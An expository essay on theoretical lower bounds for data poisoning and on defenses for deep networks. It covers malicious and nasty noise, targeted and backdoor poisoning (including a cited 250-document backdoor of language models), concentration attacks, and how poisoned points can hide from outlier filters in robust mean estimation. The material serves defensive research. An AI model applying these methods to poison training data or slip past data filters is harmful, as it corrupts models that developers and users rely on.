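# Worst-case lower bounds on data poisoning and defenses for deep networks

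## Data poisoning and what a lower bound claims

Machine-learning models learn from examples, which developers usually gather from sources they do not control, such as web pages, product reviews and photographs that strangers upload. In data poisoning, an attacker changes, adds or removes training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known attack was in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, researchers poisoned spam filters with junk mail full of words from ordinary mail, and the filters began to reject ordinary mail too.

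Learning theorists study data poisoning by proving lower bounds, which show that every learner, or every fast learner, does no better than a stated level on at least one problem in a class. A learner is any procedure that turns a training set into a model. Other researchers build data-side defenses for deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern image and language systems. Some of these defenses filter out examples that look like outliers in a network's internal vectors, and others take a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Attackers have since broken many of the filters. Whether those failures are examples of the limits in the theorems depends on exactly what a lower bound means.

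### Attackers and defenders

The defender considered here holds the whole training set, controls the training code and suspects that some of the examples are bad, without knowing which. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, lists four assets a defense may rely on: the poisoned training data, a separate clean dataset, control of the training procedure and access to the model's parameters. This defender usually lacks the clean dataset but has the other three. A company that outsources its training has a different problem, because the contractor can plant a flaw in the model regardless of the data.

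Attackers have different goals. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the overall error. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, the attacker inserts images that shift a street-sign classifier's boundary between stop signs and speed limits, and the model starts to confuse the two in general. Targeted poisoning aims at chosen test inputs, so the model might read every stop sign correctly except the one in a particular photograph. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who pastes a red square onto a few training images and labels them "dog". The trained model still recognizes a horse, but classifies the same horse with a red square as a dog.

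These goals call for different amounts of control. An indiscriminate attacker has to change the model substantially, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines how someone who controls 1% of the data could raise test error by ten percentage points. Targeted attacks need less control. They are also harder to notice, because routine monitoring detects a drop in overall accuracy but not a single misclassified photograph.

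In dirty-label poisoning, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, which a careful human check might catch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct and the attacker alters only the inputs. NIST considers clean-label poisoning realistic wherever someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, such as when attackers submit files to a malware database and antivirus tools label them. Clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, however.

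Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the data, the architecture and the training settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and often has to develop the attack on a substitute model. An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defense. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, give their attacker full knowledge of the clean data and the defense, following the old security principle that a system should not depend on secrecy. This assumption is sensible for testing a defense, but it may not describe the attackers a defender will actually face.

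### Rate and count

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, and the poison count is the number of examples in that share. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs, a 1% poisoning rate is 500 images. For LAION-400M, a web dataset of about 400 million captioned images, a 0.01% rate is 40,000 images, which an attacker can poison for about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

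The theorems usually fix the poisoning rate and let the dataset grow, so the number of poisoned examples grows too. Practical attacks often need only a fixed number. Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks on web-scale datasets that were effective with roughly 100 poisoned examples, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. When the number is fixed, the rate shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, so a bound that assumes a constant rate does not cover these attacks.

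### Error, fitting and capacity

Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. Test error is the probability that it gets a new, clean example wrong, which is what the defender cares about. Without an attacker, training error is a fair estimate of test error if there is enough data and the model is not too flexible. Poisoning makes this estimate less reliable, because training error then partly measures how well the model fits the attacker's examples.

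Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks, from the available models, one with the lowest training error. It copes well with random label errors. Suppose each label flips independently with probability η, below one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) derives that a model with true error R then disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)R. With η at 10%, a perfect model shows 10% error and a model with 5% true error shows 14%. The better model still has the lower error, so ERM finds it if the sample is large enough. When an attacker chooses what to corrupt, the better model may no longer have the lower error.

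The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is, by the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points under all eight labelings, but no set of four points under all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. More flexible classes need more data and give a poisoner more ways to cause errors. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that, for targeted attacks that replace a share η of the examples, the best achievable error is of the order of the VC dimension times η, provided that some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly. Large networks can have VC dimensions in the millions or beyond. Taken literally, the formula therefore allows even a minute poisoning rate to ruin a large network on some dataset, but that dataset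 may be unlike those used in practice.

### The order of quantifiers

The usual definition of successful learning is probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. A PAC learner must work for every distribution of inputs and every true labeling in the class. From a reasonable number of examples it has to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose test error is below ε. The promise has the form "there is a learner such that, for every distribution, it succeeds". A lower bound denies the promise, and in doing so it swaps the quantifiers:

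*For every learner there is a distribution, with a true labeling and an attacker, such that the learner fails.*

Much of this theory is stated in terms of noise rather than poisoning. In Diochnos's distinction, a coin toss decides which examples a noise adversary may change, whereas a poisoner chooses them within a budget. In the malicious noise model, the adversary may replace each example the coin selects with anything. In the nasty noise model, the adversary sees the clean dataset first and chooses which examples to corrupt, up to the rate, so it is effectively a poisoning model. A lower bound for malicious noise also holds for nasty noise, apart from chance variation in the number of corrupted examples, because the nasty adversary can imitate the malicious one.

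In a classic result, Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that under malicious noise, no learner can guarantee error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 10% error, that is about 9.1% of the examples. The proof puts all the probability on two inputs, one common and one rare. Two candidate labelings agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. The attacker presents the rare input with the wrong label often enough that its two labels appear equally often. The learner receives the same stream of data whichever labeling is true, so any answer it gives for the rare input is wrong under one of them.

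Kearns and Li fix the two-input distribution in advance and use the same one against every learner. Only the choice of true labeling depends on the learner. This makes the result stronger than the theorem's general form requires, but the theorem concerns a dataset with only two distinct inputs. Diochnos calls PAC learning's demand for success on every distribution a "weak spot" because one artificial distribution is enough for a negative result.

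A defender starts with a particular dataset and, usually, a particular architecture. The defender may then tailor a training procedure to both, and wants to know whether some procedure can withstand the attackers who are likely to appear. The lower bound does not answer this question, because it can hold even if the defender's own dataset is an easy one. For the same reason, a defense that works on photographs of dogs does not refute the bound.

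*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows how much it matters whether the learner or the distribution is fixed first, for nasty noise at rate η and a model that can answer with probabilities instead of a firm yes or no. If a single learner has to handle every distribution, the best guaranteed error is 1.5η. If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, it can get down to η. With 2% of the data corrupted, the best guaranteed error therefore drops from 3% to 2%, although the attacker is just as strong. A large enough sample of clean, unlabeled inputs can replace full knowledge of the distribution, so the η guarantee is more relevant to a defender with a trustworthy stock of unlabeled photographs.

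Attacks also seem to be weaker when the attacker's knowledge is limited, at least on the evidence so far. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing indiscriminate attacks by attackers who see only the training data are weak and often fail on deep networks. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that the success of published attacks was highly sensitive to the testing setup and might not carry over to realistic conditions. Both findings concern the attacks that existed at the time, and neither proves a limit on what attackers can do.

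### No learner, or no fast learner

The Kearns–Li bound is statistical. The poisoned data do not contain enough information to determine which labeling is true, so more computing power cannot help. Hanneke and colleagues also prove their result for learners with any amount of computing power.

A computational bound is a weaker claim. The data contain the information, but no fast algorithm can extract it, where "fast" means running in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such results commonly rest on an unproved assumption that some other problem is hard. ERM can be hard in this sense. Diochnos explains that, with noisy labels, minimizing the training error is tractable for symmetric Boolean functions, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are on, but computationally hard for monotone conjunctions, which require every input on some list to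 be on. The data suffice in both cases. Blanc's algorithm for the 1.5η guarantee is efficient only if something else performs ERM for it on request, so the hard part may be the ERM step.

The defender's response should depend on whether the bound is statistical or computational. To get around a statistical bound, the defender needs outside information (clean data, a check on where examples came from) or an assumption about the data. A computational bound rules out fast methods, where "fast" describes how running time grows with the size of the dataset. Since the defender has one dataset of fixed size, a slow method might still be practical.

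### Three verdicts on a broken defense

If an adaptive attack gets poisoned data past a filter, the filter may have failed because no defense could have worked at that poisoning rate on that data, as a lower bound would imply. One filter's failure is weak evidence for this, since the bound covers all learners. The evidence would be stronger if the attack worked for the same reason as the proof, by producing a training set that looks just as it would if the attacker's labels were true, and if unrelated defenses failed at about the rate in the bound's formula. A single defense that withstands every attack of the same kind, on the same data at the same rate, rules this explanation out. To attribute the failure to a computational bound, one would also want to see a slow method succeed where fast ones fail.

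The size of the damage also helps show whether a lower bound explains an attack. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a linear classifier of film reviews from 12% to 23% by adding only 3% poisoned data. That much poison can hide at most three extra mistakes per hundred clean examples when a worse model is compared with a better one. With ample data, a learner that minimized its training mistakes would therefore lose about three points of accuracy. The other eight must have another cause, such as too little data or training that minimizes a surrogate loss instead of the number of mistakes. The bound must also match the attacker's goal. A theorem about overall error cannot by itself explain a backdoor, which leaves overall error almost unchanged.

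Alternatively, the bound may overstate the difficulty, because it permits far more damage than any attacker can do to this dataset. Failed attacks don't establish this, since a better attack may exist. An upper bound on the damage from a whole class of attacks is much stronger evidence. For distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues computed an approximate upper bound of 7% test error with 30% poisoned data added, where the worst-case formula for malicious noise would allow about 30% error. However, their filter used the true center of each class. When it estimated the centers from the poisoned data instead, an attack raised the error to 40%. The 7% figure therefore assumes information that defenders usually lack, because they have no clean dataset from which to compute the centers.

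Another possibility is that the bound omits structure, meaning that the defender's data have some property that the distribution in the proof lacks. Evidence for this verdict has to identify the property and show that a defense using it does better, and ideally that the advantage disappears without it. Blanc gives a theoretical example. If a model must give firm answers, the best guaranteed error under nasty noise is 2η, but the proof relies on a single input that recurs many times in the dataset. Without such heavy inputs, firm answers can do about as well as probabilistic ones. In the experiments by Steinhardt and colleagues, the property is separation. The two digits form well-separated classes, whereas the film reviews have many irrelevant features that can conceal poison. The digits therefore support the last two verdicts, since the low ceiling shows that the bound overstates the danger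 and the separation suggests why.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker can make some of those assumptions false. If a filter works only because poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones, an attacker who knows about the filter will try to move the poisoned examples closer. A gap between two classes of clean images is harder to remove, at least for an attacker who controls a small part of the training set.

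## How many poisoned examples defeat every learner

A lower bound can explain a broken defense only if the attacker had roughly as many poisoned examples as the proof needs. Suppose an attacker controls 150 of the 50,000 images in a training set the size of CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Researchers have planted working backdoors with that many images. At this rate, the theorems predict anything from almost no damage to total failure, mostly because they measure different kinds of damage. Most of the theorems concern two-class problems, so suppose the task is to tell dogs from everything else.

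### Two labelings that fit the same data

The best-known bound on overall error comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their threshold of ε/(1 + ε) follows from the two-input argument given earlier, in which the attacker mislabels a rare input until both of its labels are equally common. If the rare input has probability ε, correctly labeled copies arrive at rate (1 − η)ε and the attacker's copies at rate η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). Kearns and Li's version needs four inputs because the learner in their model asks separately for positive and negative examples, but the arithmetic is the same.

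For a target error of 10%, this means η = 1/11. On average, out of every eleven examples, one is the rare input with its true label, one is the rare input with the wrong label, and nine are the common input. A learner that succeeds with 95% probability under one labeling must fail with at least 95% probability under the other. An attacker with a rate above 1/11 can leave some examples clean.

The argument requires only that the class of models contain two labelings that conflict in this way, so it covers deep networks as well as simple rules. But the damage it guarantees is small. Solving for the error instead of the rate shows that an attacker with rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η), which is about 0.3% in the example.

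A learner can halve the error of η/(1 − η) by randomizing its predictions. If it predicts each label half the time on the rare input, it is wrong half the time whichever label is correct. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner can get an error below half of η/(1 − η). Blanc proves that a learner can approach this limit with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. The best earlier method with a sample of that size only reduced the error to six sevenths of η/(1 − η).

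The flexibility of the class matters much more when the learner sees only one kind of example. For rules that require every feature on some list to be present or absent, Kearns and Li prove that a learner with only positive examples can tolerate only a poisoning rate below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error and n is the number of features. With 101 features and a 10% error target, the limit is 0.1%. In the proof, each of many candidate rules excludes a different input, and the attacker supplies the excluded input as often as the others occur. An outlier detector trained only on supposedly normal data is in a similar position, so poisoned data may harm it more than the bound for ordinary classifiers suggests.

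### Why choosing the examples doubles the damage

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the nasty noise model, which lets the attacker choose the examples to corrupt. This doubles the error that the attacker can force on a learner that must commit to one label, from about η to 2η. In the example, suppose one disputed image appears 300 times in the clean training set, or 0.6% of the data. The attacker changes the label on 150 of these copies, or 0.3% of the data. Each change removes a correct label and adds a false one, so 150 copies now carry each label. Whichever label the learner picks is wrong under one of the two labelings, which gives an error of 0.6%.

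An attacker who can only upload new images cannot remove the correct copies. The attacker can at most match them one for one, so with 150 uploads the disputed image would be one with about 150 clean copies. The malicious-noise figure of 0.3% is therefore the better guide to poisoning by upload, and the nasty-noise figure is the better guide when the attacker can edit the dataset.

These bounds are close to the best possible. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that for every class learnable without noise, a brute-force search for the model that agrees best with the data achieves an error of order η under either kind of noise, given unlimited running time. They also show how to convert a learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, if the original learner works for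 every distribution. So the attacker's freedom to choose which examples to corrupt adds at most about η to the error. With unlimited data and computing power, 150 bad images in 50,000 should lower accuracy by well under one percentage point.

### When the attacker knows the test input

A targeted attacker sees the test input before poisoning the training data and can use the whole budget to cause an error on that input. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error against such an attacker is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension.

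Suppose there are ten rare images, and the class contains a model for every way of labeling them. Each image makes up 0.25% of the data, so it appears about 125 times among the 50,000 examples. An attacker who knows which of the ten will be the test image can replace all its copies with correctly labeled ordinary images, using about 125 of the 150 changes. The remaining data gives no information about the missing image's label, so the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time. The same attack works for any of the ten, which together account for 2.5% of test inputs, so the forced error is 1.25%, about four times the Kearns–Li figure. This error grows in proportion to the number of rare images.

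The targeted attacker makes a new set of changes for each test input, which an attacker who wants to raise overall error can't do because the same 150 changes would have to erase all ten images at once. The result therefore measures how many test inputs are vulnerable one at a time, and a model trained on any single poisoned dataset might still get nearly all of them right.

The formal theorem states that the attacker can force an error of at least the smaller of c·dη and 1%, where c is a positive constant. The theorem never guarantees an error above 1%, but the construction above allows a much larger one. If d equally likely images each appear well under 150 times, the attacker can erase any of them, and the error approaches one half.

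To prove the matching upper bound, Hanneke and colleagues split the training set of m examples into about 7ηm parts, train a model on each part and take a majority vote. With 150 poisoned images out of 50,000, this requires 1,050 models, each trained on about 48 images. The guarantee is sound, but a model trained on so few images will usually be inaccurate. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which comes from research on voting defenses, replaces the VC dimension with the number of clean examples that the task itself requires.

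### When no model fits the data perfectly

Hanneke and colleagues' dη result assumes that some model in the class makes no mistakes on clean data. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and measures excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best model in the class. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. This is much larger than dη when dη is small. For example, with d = 1 and η = 0.3%, dη is 0.3% and √(dη) is about 5.5%.

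Their proof starts from a biased coin. The learner sees m tosses and must predict one more. The attacker sees that last toss in advance and may alter a share η of the others. The first case is a deterministic learner, which always gives the same firm answer to the same data. As the coin's bias moves from mostly tails to mostly heads, this learner must switch its answer somewhere. Near the switching point, chance variation of order √m in the number of heads decides which answer it gives. An attacker who can alter that many tosses can nearly always make it give the wrong answer. The error gets close to 1 even when η is of order 1/√m, which is about 0.4% for 50,000 tosses.

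A randomized learner avoids the sharp switch by raising its probability of answering "heads" gradually. But to avoid making too many mistakes when there is no attack, it has to answer "heads" nearly always when the coin's bias is √η above one half and nearly never when it is √η below. The probability therefore has to climb from near 0 to near 1 over a range of width 2√η. The attacker can move the apparent bias by η in either direction, and the range contains about 1/√η steps of that size, so the probability must change by about √η on at least one step. An attacker who chooses a coin whose bias lies at that step raises the learner's error by about √η.

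With d coins, each has about m/d tosses in the data, so the attacker's budget covers a share dη of any one coin's tosses, and the gain becomes √(dη). The proof draws each bias independently at random so that the learner cannot work out one coin's bias from the others.

Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a single fixed distribution on which the attacker can force this excess error at infinitely many sample sizes, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reliably help. They also show that for any randomized learner there is another that does just as well against an attacker who sees its random bits, so in principle a defender doesn't need to keep those bits secret.

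### Which test inputs are at risk

The bounds so far concern the worst distribution for a class. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) start instead from a given dataset and ask which test inputs an attacker could make any learner misclassify. Roughly, these are the inputs on which low-error models disagree. If two models both fit nearly all the training data, the defender cannot tell which was right before the poisoning, so they cannot trust either model's label where the two differ.

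Their procedure checks an input by adding many copies of it to the training set with one label, finding the model with the fewest mistakes, and repeating this with the other label. If only one label is compatible with low error on the original data, the learner can output that label with a guarantee that it is correct as long as the true labeling belongs to the class and the attacker changed no more than the stated share of the examples.

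This analysis is much closer to a defender's question than the worst-case formulas are, but it cannot guarantee anything about a new image if the network is flexible enough to fit the training set together with either label for that image. A useful answer would require justifying a smaller class of models, for example by showing that training reaches only some of the functions the network could represent.

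### Making a rare failure common

Another line of work starts from the fact that the trained model depends on which clean examples were collected. For a fixed test image, let μ be the probability, over random clean training sets, that the resulting model gets it wrong. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that an attacker can make this occasional failure nearly certain by changing on the order of √m of the m training examples.

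The reason is concentration of measure. In 50,000 fair coin tosses, the number of heads has a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 112, so the chance of 25,260 heads or more is about 1%. Someone who can turn 260 tails into heads raises that chance to about 50%. Something similar holds for every event with a non-negligible probability, as long as the tosses, or training examples, are independent. Almost every sequence of length m is within order √m changes of one in which the event occurs. If the event is that the trained model misclassifies a particular image, then changing order √m examples in nearly any clean training set is enough to cause the error.

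According to Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) had already proved that such attacks exist, but it gave no fast way to find them, and the attacker needed the complete training set in advance. Earlier fast attacks had to change a constant fraction of the data to raise the error to 50%. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack runs in polynomial time and changes only order √m of the m training examples. It processes the examples one at a time, without access to later ones, and every replacement has a correct label. The attacker doesn't need access to the learner's internals but does need to run the learner. For a deep network, each run means training a model, so an attack that is fast in theory may still require far too much computation.

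The theorem applies to deterministic learners and assumes that μ is at least some constant, however small. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) weakens that assumption for the corresponding attack on test inputs, where the initial failure probability may shrink like one over a power of the input's size. Both results require some initial probability of failure. If every clean training set produces a model that reads a stop sign correctly, the theorem provides no attack that would make the model misread it.

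As Hanneke and colleagues observe, these results also don't determine what fraction of test inputs is vulnerable, so they don't conflict with the targeted bound. Changing √m out of m examples is a rate of 1/√m, which shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. For a fixed class containing a model that fits perfectly, the error given by the dη formula shrinks toward zero too. With more data, fewer inputs have a noticeable failure probability to begin with, but the attack still works on those that do.

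### The bounds applied to 150 images

To put the concentration result next to the others, one needs an actual count. A standard concentration inequality gives a number of changes that always suffices to raise an event from probability μ to probability ρ:

√(m/2) · (√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/(1 − ρ)))

For m = 50,000, μ = 1% and ρ = 50%, this is about 470 changes. A looser formula, (2/(1 − ρ)) · √(m ln(2/μ)), gives about 2,060. Both figures are for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

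| Attacker's aim | Formula | Result for 150 of 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Raise overall error, with chance picking the examples | η/(1 − η) | 0.30% error, or 0.15% if the learner randomizes |
| Raise overall error, with the attacker picking the examples | 2η | 0.60% error, or 0.45% if the learner randomizes |
| Get a known test input wrong | order dη | no meaningful limit once d exceeds a few hundred |
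| Make a 1% failure on one input a 50% failure | order √m | 150 is too few: 470 to 2,060 changes are known to suffice |

On a test set of 10,000 images, the overall-error figures amount to 30 or 60 extra mistakes. No learner can guarantee fewer on the worst dataset, and a particular learner may make more. The matching guarantees require a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, and 50,000 images are far too few for a large network. If poisoning at this rate lowers such a network's accuracy by five points, these bounds don't explain the loss, but the theory doesn't rule it out either.

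The targeted formula fails in the opposite direction, because its value is too large to limit the damage. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and with η at 0.3%, dη reaches 1 when d is about 333. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, has a VC dimension of 3,073, so dη is about 9. For a network with ten million parameters and a VC dimension of at least that order, dη is 30,000 or more.

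The theorem also doesn't show that the poison causes the errors. If ten million equally likely images had unrelated labels, a training set of 50,000 would contain at most 0.5% of them, and any learner would have to guess on the rest even without an attacker. Real networks recognize dogs they have never seen, so the labels of real photographs are not unrelated in this way. At this scale, the theorem's worst case is a dataset that no learner could learn from anyway, which is strong evidence that the bound omits structure real data has.

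The concentration count is more informative, but it is only an upper bound on the number of changes an attacker needs. An attacker with a particular target may need fewer. In the coin example, 150 changes already raise the probability of the 1% event to about 16%. The count also depends only weakly on how rare the failure is. For a failure that occurs in one clean training set out of a billion, the tighter formula gives about 850 changes instead of 470. However, a defender cannot measure whether a given stop sign fails once in a billion training sets or never.

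### Inputs with a trigger

None of these figures explains a backdoor that works with 150 images. Kearns and Li measure error on the distribution that produced the clean training data, and they remark that very unlikely examples can be "ignored" because they contribute almost nothing to the error. Images with the attacker's trigger are very unlikely under that distribution, so the 0.3% lower bound cannot explain the backdoor, and a proof that overall error stays below 0.6% would not rule it out.

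The targeted bounds have the same gap, because they too draw the test input from the clean distribution. The concentration attack applies to any fixed input, including one with a trigger, but only if models trained on clean data sometimes give that input the attacker's label. It also deals with only one chosen event at a time. For a backdoor, the event would be a clean model assigning nearly every triggered image to the attacker's class, which may be far too unlikely for the theorem to be useful.

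The idea behind the Kearns–Li proof carries over, and it suggests why backdoors need so few poisoned examples. To make two labelings indistinguishable, the attacker must add as many wrongly labeled copies of the disputed input as there are correct ones. If a disputed image makes up 1% of the clean data, the attacker must match about 500 correct copies and gains up to 1% in error. If it makes up 0.01%, the attacker must match about five and gains up to 0.01%. A trigger the attacker invents appears in no clean examples, so the attacker has no correct copies to match.

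## Contamination that fast algorithms cannot remove

Removing the contamination may require an impractically long search even when no statistical bound rules it out. Theorists have studied this possibility most closely for robust mean estimation. The defender has a set of points in n dimensions, knows that an attacker has corrupted a share η of them, and wants to estimate the mean of the clean distribution. The points could be the representations of the dog images in a training set, meaning the vectors that a late layer of a network computes for those images. Many filters score an example by its distance from an estimated center, so a poisoner who can move the estimate can weaken the filter.

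### How close fast methods get

Suppose the clean points follow a Gaussian with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In one dimension, the median is a good estimate of the mean, and 1% of bad points move it by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The Tukey median generalizes this to higher dimensions by finding a point that lies near the median in every direction. Its error is also of order η, regardless of the number of dimensions. But *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) notes that the Tukey median is NP-hard to compute on worst-case data, which is strong evidence that no fast method can always find it.

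Taking the median of each coordinate separately is fast, but the small errors in the coordinates combine into a total error of order η√n, where η is the poisoning rate and n is the number of dimensions. For the 2,048-dimensional representations of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this error is about 0.45 standard deviations at a 1% poisoning rate.

In 2016, researchers found a fast filter whose error does not grow with n. It looks for a direction in which the data are more spread out than clean points would be, removes the points furthest out along it, and repeats. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) explain in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* what limits this filter's accuracy. Some clean points lie about √log(1/η) standard deviations from the mean, so the filter cannot safely remove points closer than that. An attacker who puts all the poison at that distance on one side moves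 the mean by about η√log(1/η). Ignoring constants, the error at η = 1% is about 0.021 standard deviations instead of 0.010, because √log(1/η) is 2.1. At a rate of one in a million, the error would still be less than four times as large as it would be without this factor.

### The hidden direction

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no fast method can close this gap. The evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function of one example, such as whether its first coordinate exceeds 2, and receives the function's average over the data distribution, accurate to within a tolerance τ. With real data, answering one query takes about 1/τ² examples, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million. Spectral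 methods, methods based on moments and many kinds of local search fit this model. A lower bound for the model needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't apply to algorithms that work in other ways, for instance by comparing individual examples with one another.

The construction starts from a one-dimensional distribution A that is close, but not identical, to a standard Gaussian. The attacker picks a secret direction v. The contaminated points follow A along v and a standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v.

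Trying random directions is unlikely to find v, because in high dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to v, and the data projected onto such a direction look Gaussian except for an exponentially small difference. An algorithm could instead compare moments. The k-th moment along a direction is the average of the k-th power of the projected values, so the first moment is the mean and the second reflects the spread. If the third moment of A differed from the Gaussian's, an algorithm could estimate the averages of all n³ products of three coordinates and work out v from them. The construction therefore makes the first k moments of A equal to those of the standard Gaussian, so the algorithm has to estimate on the order of n^(k+1) averages instead.

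The proof shows that more cleverly chosen queries don't help much either. The space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Once the low moments match, the datasets for two such directions are almost uncorrelated, so a query that detects one hidden direction is nearly useless for detecting the others. The algorithm must therefore make either exponentially many queries or extremely precise ones. According to *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025), the precise queries require roughly n^(k/2) examples, whereas an algorithm with unlimited time needs only a number proportional to n. For n = 2,048 dimensions, n^(k/2) is about four million when k = 4 and more than eight billion when k = 6. The same paper describes a test outside the statistical query model that, for some choices of A,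 needs only about the square root of n^(k/2) examples and runs in slightly more than polynomial time.

To apply this to poisoning, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart construct A by slightly altering a Gaussian with nonzero mean. They leave the tails unchanged and add a small polynomial correction in the middle, so that the low moments match those of a Gaussian centered at zero. The clean mean lies some distance from zero along v, but a fast query algorithm cannot distinguish the data from clean data centered at zero. They conclude that any statistical query algorithm with error well below η√log(1/η) needs more than polynomial resources as η shrinks.

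They also give an algorithm with error of order η that runs in time about n raised to a multiple of √log(1/η). For a fixed η such as 1%, this is a fixed power of n, though the power may be too large to be practical. Searching a fine grid of directions takes time exponential in n, which is infeasible in 2,048 dimensions.

The polynomial correction lowers the density in some places and raises it in others, so the attacker has to remove clean points as well as add bad ones. If the attacker can only add points, the gap closes. For this case, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order η, within a factor of √2 of the best possible. It examines several directions at once, because a clean point may lie far out along one direction but rarely does so along many. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) aims for the same accuracy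 in linear regression. Beyond Gaussians, *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) shows that any class of distributions learnable from clean samples stays learnable when an attacker adds corruptions, but not necessarily when the attacker removes samples. A poisoner who uploads images to a public website can only add points, and is therefore the weaker kind of attacker.

### Larger gaps

Estimating the spread of the clean points is harder than estimating their center, even if the attacker can only add points. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that in n dimensions, fast statistical query algorithms need close to n² examples to estimate the spread in every direction to within a factor of two. With unlimited time, a number proportional to n would be enough. Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images. For representations with 2,048 dimensions, this is more than n but far less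 than n², which is about four million.

In the hard case, the clean points vary less than normal along the secret direction v, and the attacker adds points on both sides to restore the normal variance. For example, if the clean variance along v is 0.5 and the attacker controls 1% of the data, placing poison about seven standard deviations out on each side brings the variance back to 1. The poisoned points are still about as far from the center as clean ones. In 2,048 dimensions, a typical clean point is about 45.2 units away and a typical poisoned one about 45.8, a difference smaller than the ordinary variation of about 0.7. However, the poison raises the fourth moment along v to about 28, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so a fast method may need far fewer than four million examples in this case.

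*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) uses the hidden direction in regression, where the examples have numerical labels. Given the label, the inputs look Gaussian except along one direction, where their first three moments match those of a Gaussian.

The gap for estimating the mean also grows if the defender knows less about the clean data. Hopkins and Li assume the defender knows only that the clean distribution's p-th moment is bounded in every direction. With unlimited computing time, the best achievable error is of order η^(1−1/p), while known fast methods reach only order √η. The table gives these errors in standard deviations for a 1% poisoning rate, omitting constant factors.

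| Clean data and attacker | Unlimited time | Known fast methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, attacker only adds points | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian, attacker adds and removes points | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Bounded tenth moment | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Bounded fourth moment | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| Bounded variance only | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The statistical query model cannot explain the gap for bounded moments. A modest number of queries provides enough information to reach the smaller error, but the known ways of computing an estimate from the answers take exponential time, which the model does not count. Hopkins and Li rely instead on the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture that it is NP-hard to tell two kinds of graph apart. In the first kind, a random walk that starts inside any small set of vertices almost always leaves it on the first step. In the second, there is a small set where a walk that starts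 inside almost always stays inside on the first step.

Existing methods that use higher moments have to certify that the moment is small in every direction. Hopkins and Li prove that doing this quickly, without further assumptions, would refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, this rules out one approach to a better estimator, but not others. They rule out every fast estimator only under a stronger, nonstandard version of the hypothesis, and for a different condition called resilience, which limits how far the mean moves when a small share of the points are deleted.

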